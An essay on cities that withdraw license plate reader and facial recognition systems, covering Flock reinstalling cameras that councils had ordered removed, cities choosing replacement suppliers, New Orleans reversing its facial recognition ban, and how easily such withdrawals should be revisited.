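Evanston gave Flock 30 days' notice on 26 August 2025 and told it to shut down 19 cameras, 18 of them fixed to poles. By 8 September the company had taken down 15 of the 18. It then put them back, apparently without the city's permission, according to Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*. The city sent a cease-and-desist order and wrapped the cameras in plastic. Flock did not tell the newspaper why it had reinstalled them.

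Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused its Flock licence plate camera programme in October 2025, switching off and removing 16 cameras while officials studied the risks. In late November, Flock technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge, following a work order that should have been cancelled, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). The city called this a material breach and ended the contract. Flock representative Kevin Kane said the company had removed both cameras and nobody had accessed any data, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*.

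Similar failures have happened elsewhere.

| City | What the city wanted | What happened | Flock's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evanston, Illinois, 2025 | 19 cameras off and removed | The company took down 15, then put them back | None to the local newspaper |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 2025 | All cameras off during a review | Technicians installed two more | An old work order |
| Eugene, Oregon, 2025 | 57 cameras off | At least one kept recording for weeks | No reply to The Record |
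| Verona, Wisconsin | Three cameras removed | Weeks of waiting, with bags over the cameras | An employee was unsure whether they could be disabled remotely |
| Grass Valley, California, 2026 | Cameras gone after cancellation | A crew replaced cameras that police had taken down | An automated maintenance system |

In Grass Valley, Flock said that police had removed the cameras before it had finished processing the cancellation, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*. This is believable, because a maintenance system that treats every missing camera as a fault will send somebody to replace it. The same mechanism could explain Cambridge. The excuse is less persuasive in September 2026, because the company had had a year since Evanston to make cancellations block new work orders. Neither account explains Eugene, where the camera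 was not supposed to be running at all.

Whatever the cause, the cameras recorded by default and the city had to notice. In Eugene, a resident, Ky Fireside, saw on an online portal that the cameras were still recording plates, nearly 8,500 in 30 days. Fireside told The Record that the city could not switch the cameras off itself. Verona's staff had the same problem, and Flock also told them not to take the cameras down themselves, according to emails that 404 Media obtained and reported in *Flock objects to our removing their equipment*. This is why several cities have covered their cameras with rubbish bags.

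A council can reduce the risk through the wording of its motion. When Fort Collins, Colorado, voted 6–1 in June 2026 to cancel its contract, it also directed that data collection stop and the cameras come down (Baker, 2026, *Fort Collins drops Flock surveillance, directs data collection to stop*). Alexandria, Virginia, set a date when its police chief told Flock on a Tuesday in October 2026 that the cameras would be shut off that Friday (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). Staff should then check the supplier's portal every day until the last camera is gone. A contract can also require a switch that the city controls.

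### A new supplier for the same function

Some cities that leave Flock buy license plate readers from a competitor. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that privacy experts consider the alternatives no better. Whether they are right depends on what people objected to about Flock.

| Objection | Can a new supplier answer it? |
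| --- | --- |
| Federal agents reach the data through a national search feature | Largely, if the new system has none, though a court can still order disclosure |
| The supplier ignores instructions | Yes, if the new one is more reliable or the city holds the switch |
| An officer tracks somebody for private reasons | No, because this depends on how the police check their own staff |
| The cameras record drivers suspected of nothing | No, because every plate reader does this |

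In Santa Cruz, California, the council and most of the public speakers disagreed about whether replacing the Flock system would undo the decision to withdraw it. In January 2026 members voted 6–1 to end the Flock contract but left the city free to hire another supplier, Santa Cruz Local (2026) reported. Councilmember Susie O'Hara said the city needed "a partner who can take criticism seriously". Peter Gelblum of the local ACLU chapter argued that another company's system could be misused in the same way, and that the only way to protect the data was not to collect it.

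South Pasadena's withdrawal was partial. The council declined to renew a contract for 14 cameras while staff looked for other suppliers, but a second Flock contract kept 13 more running, according to LAist's *South Pasadena cancels contract with Flock Safety, citing privacy concerns*. Residents were angry that agencies with access to the city's data had passed plate-reader records to immigration agents. As long as the city shares data from the remaining 13 cameras in the same way, records of drivers who pass them could still reach immigration agents.

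Councilmember Jon Primuth worried about changing supplier because so many neighbouring cities use Flock. A plate reader finds more cars when it belongs to the network that the surrounding police use. But the residents feared the same wide sharing that makes the network useful. A city that changes supplier to limit sharing has to accept that its police will find fewer cars.

Albany, California, rejected a replacement contract with Motorola that would have cut the number of cameras from 34 to 24. The city had sought suppliers with a record of openness and public dashboards. Aleksey reported that four members voted against the contract and one abstained. Robin López asked which of his colleagues had lived under surveillance, and said another agency using Flock had wrongly run his plate as stolen. John Miki wanted police to have the right tools, but said residents did not trust the companies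 or believe they could keep others from misusing the data. López's argument applies to any plate reader, but a supplier that earned residents' trust could satisfy Miki, so the vote does not settle how the council would respond to a better offer.

A council can vote to leave a supplier and then vote to replace it without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, on a seven-member council, three members are content with the present plate-reading cameras, two want cameras from another supplier, and two want none. The council votes 4–3 to leave the supplier. If the first three prefer any cameras to none, it then votes 5–2 to buy new ones. Residents who took the first vote as the end of plate readers will feel cheated.

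A council can avoid this by voting first on whether it wants plate readers at all. If most members want them under some terms, the search for a new supplier is a renegotiation, and the old cameras should stay off until it ends. Alexandria has done roughly this. After the cancellation, its council planned to consider rules for any future surveillance technology, and the vice mayor said the city was not switching vendors.

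Denver, by contrast, approved its contract before passing a law to govern the cameras. Members of its surveillance task force and other groups had urged the council to reject Axon because no such law existed. They also complained that the council had received the contract only five days before a committee vote (Denver Surveillance Task Force members and community organizations). Councilmember Kevin Flynn thought the contract contained stronger safeguards than an ordinance would. Another supporter, in a message headed *Last night's vote on Axon*, wanted the council to write the ordinance during the contract's single year. That plan is reasonable only if the council makes a decision by the end of the year, when the police will already have their plate data on the same Axon platform as their body-camera footage.

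In October 2026 the city council of Reno, Nevada, voted 5–2 to replace Flock with an eight-year, $21.8 million Axon agreement that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Residents who opposed plate reading now face a longer commitment than Denver's, and the agreement bundles the cameras with other products. Reno therefore has much less room to change course than Denver does.

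### New Orleans bans facial recognition and lets it back

In 2020 New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition, along with most plate readers and devices that imitate mobile-phone masts to locate phones. The police had admitted hiding their use of facial recognition from the council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group that later urged the council to keep the ban.

In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to allow facial recognition again. Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups supported the change. The new ordinance limited the software to 39 violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). That report also says police needed a judge's approval, but the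 council had dropped this requirement before the vote because criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. The ACLU of Louisiana said the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted there was no evidence it would reduce violence.

The police then exceeded the new limits. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by a former police officer, runs a network of more than 5,000 cameras mounted on volunteers' property and added live facial recognition in 2022. From early 2023 until April 2025, the cameras sent alerts to officers' phones when a face matched a watchlist. At least 34 arrests followed, and none appeared in the quarterly reports that the ordinance required, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, calls this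 a clear violation of the 2022 rules, which allowed searches only in specific cases.

In 2025, two council members proposed an ordinance to legalise live alerts. It would have forbidden use of the data for immigration enforcement, but opponents told Bolts that the city could not keep that promise under state and federal pressure, citing Act 399, a new Louisiana law that penalises officials who obstruct immigration agents. One sponsor, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In September 2026, the city turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026).

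The council banned the technology after the police concealed their use of it, then allowed it again because crime had risen. A rise in crime may be a good reason to want a tool back, but it had no bearing on whether the police would now report what they did with it, and within months they were concealing its use again.

### Whether a withdrawal should stay open to revision

If permission must remain open to revision, refusal probably should too. A council elected in 2022 has as much right to decide as one elected in 2020. Technology and suppliers also change, and a city that left Flock because of national searches might reasonably accept cameras that don't allow them. A ban can also harm people nobody consulted, such as victims of crimes the tool would have helped solve.

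The case against easy revision is that a police department with paid staff can keep asking for longer than volunteers can keep objecting. Suppose each attempt to bring a system back has a one-in-ten chance of success, regardless of earlier results. After ten yearly attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 65%. If the council considers a request only once every four years, the department gets two attempts in the same ten years and the chance is 19%. One success is enough, because an ordinary permission has no end date.

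Requests to readmit a system tend to come when crime is high and people are frightened. Crime often falls after a peak anyway, so a council that agrees may credit the system with a fall it didn't cause.

These objections justify a slower process but not a permanent ban. A city could refuse to reconsider a withdrawn system for two years unless the department brings new evidence. The department would have to show that the reason for the withdrawal no longer applies. In New Orleans, that would have meant an independent check on police reporting before the first search. A readmitted system should have an end date, so that its supporters must win approval again. While a system is withdrawn, an emergency exception like the one in San Diego's ordinance can cover a single urgent case.
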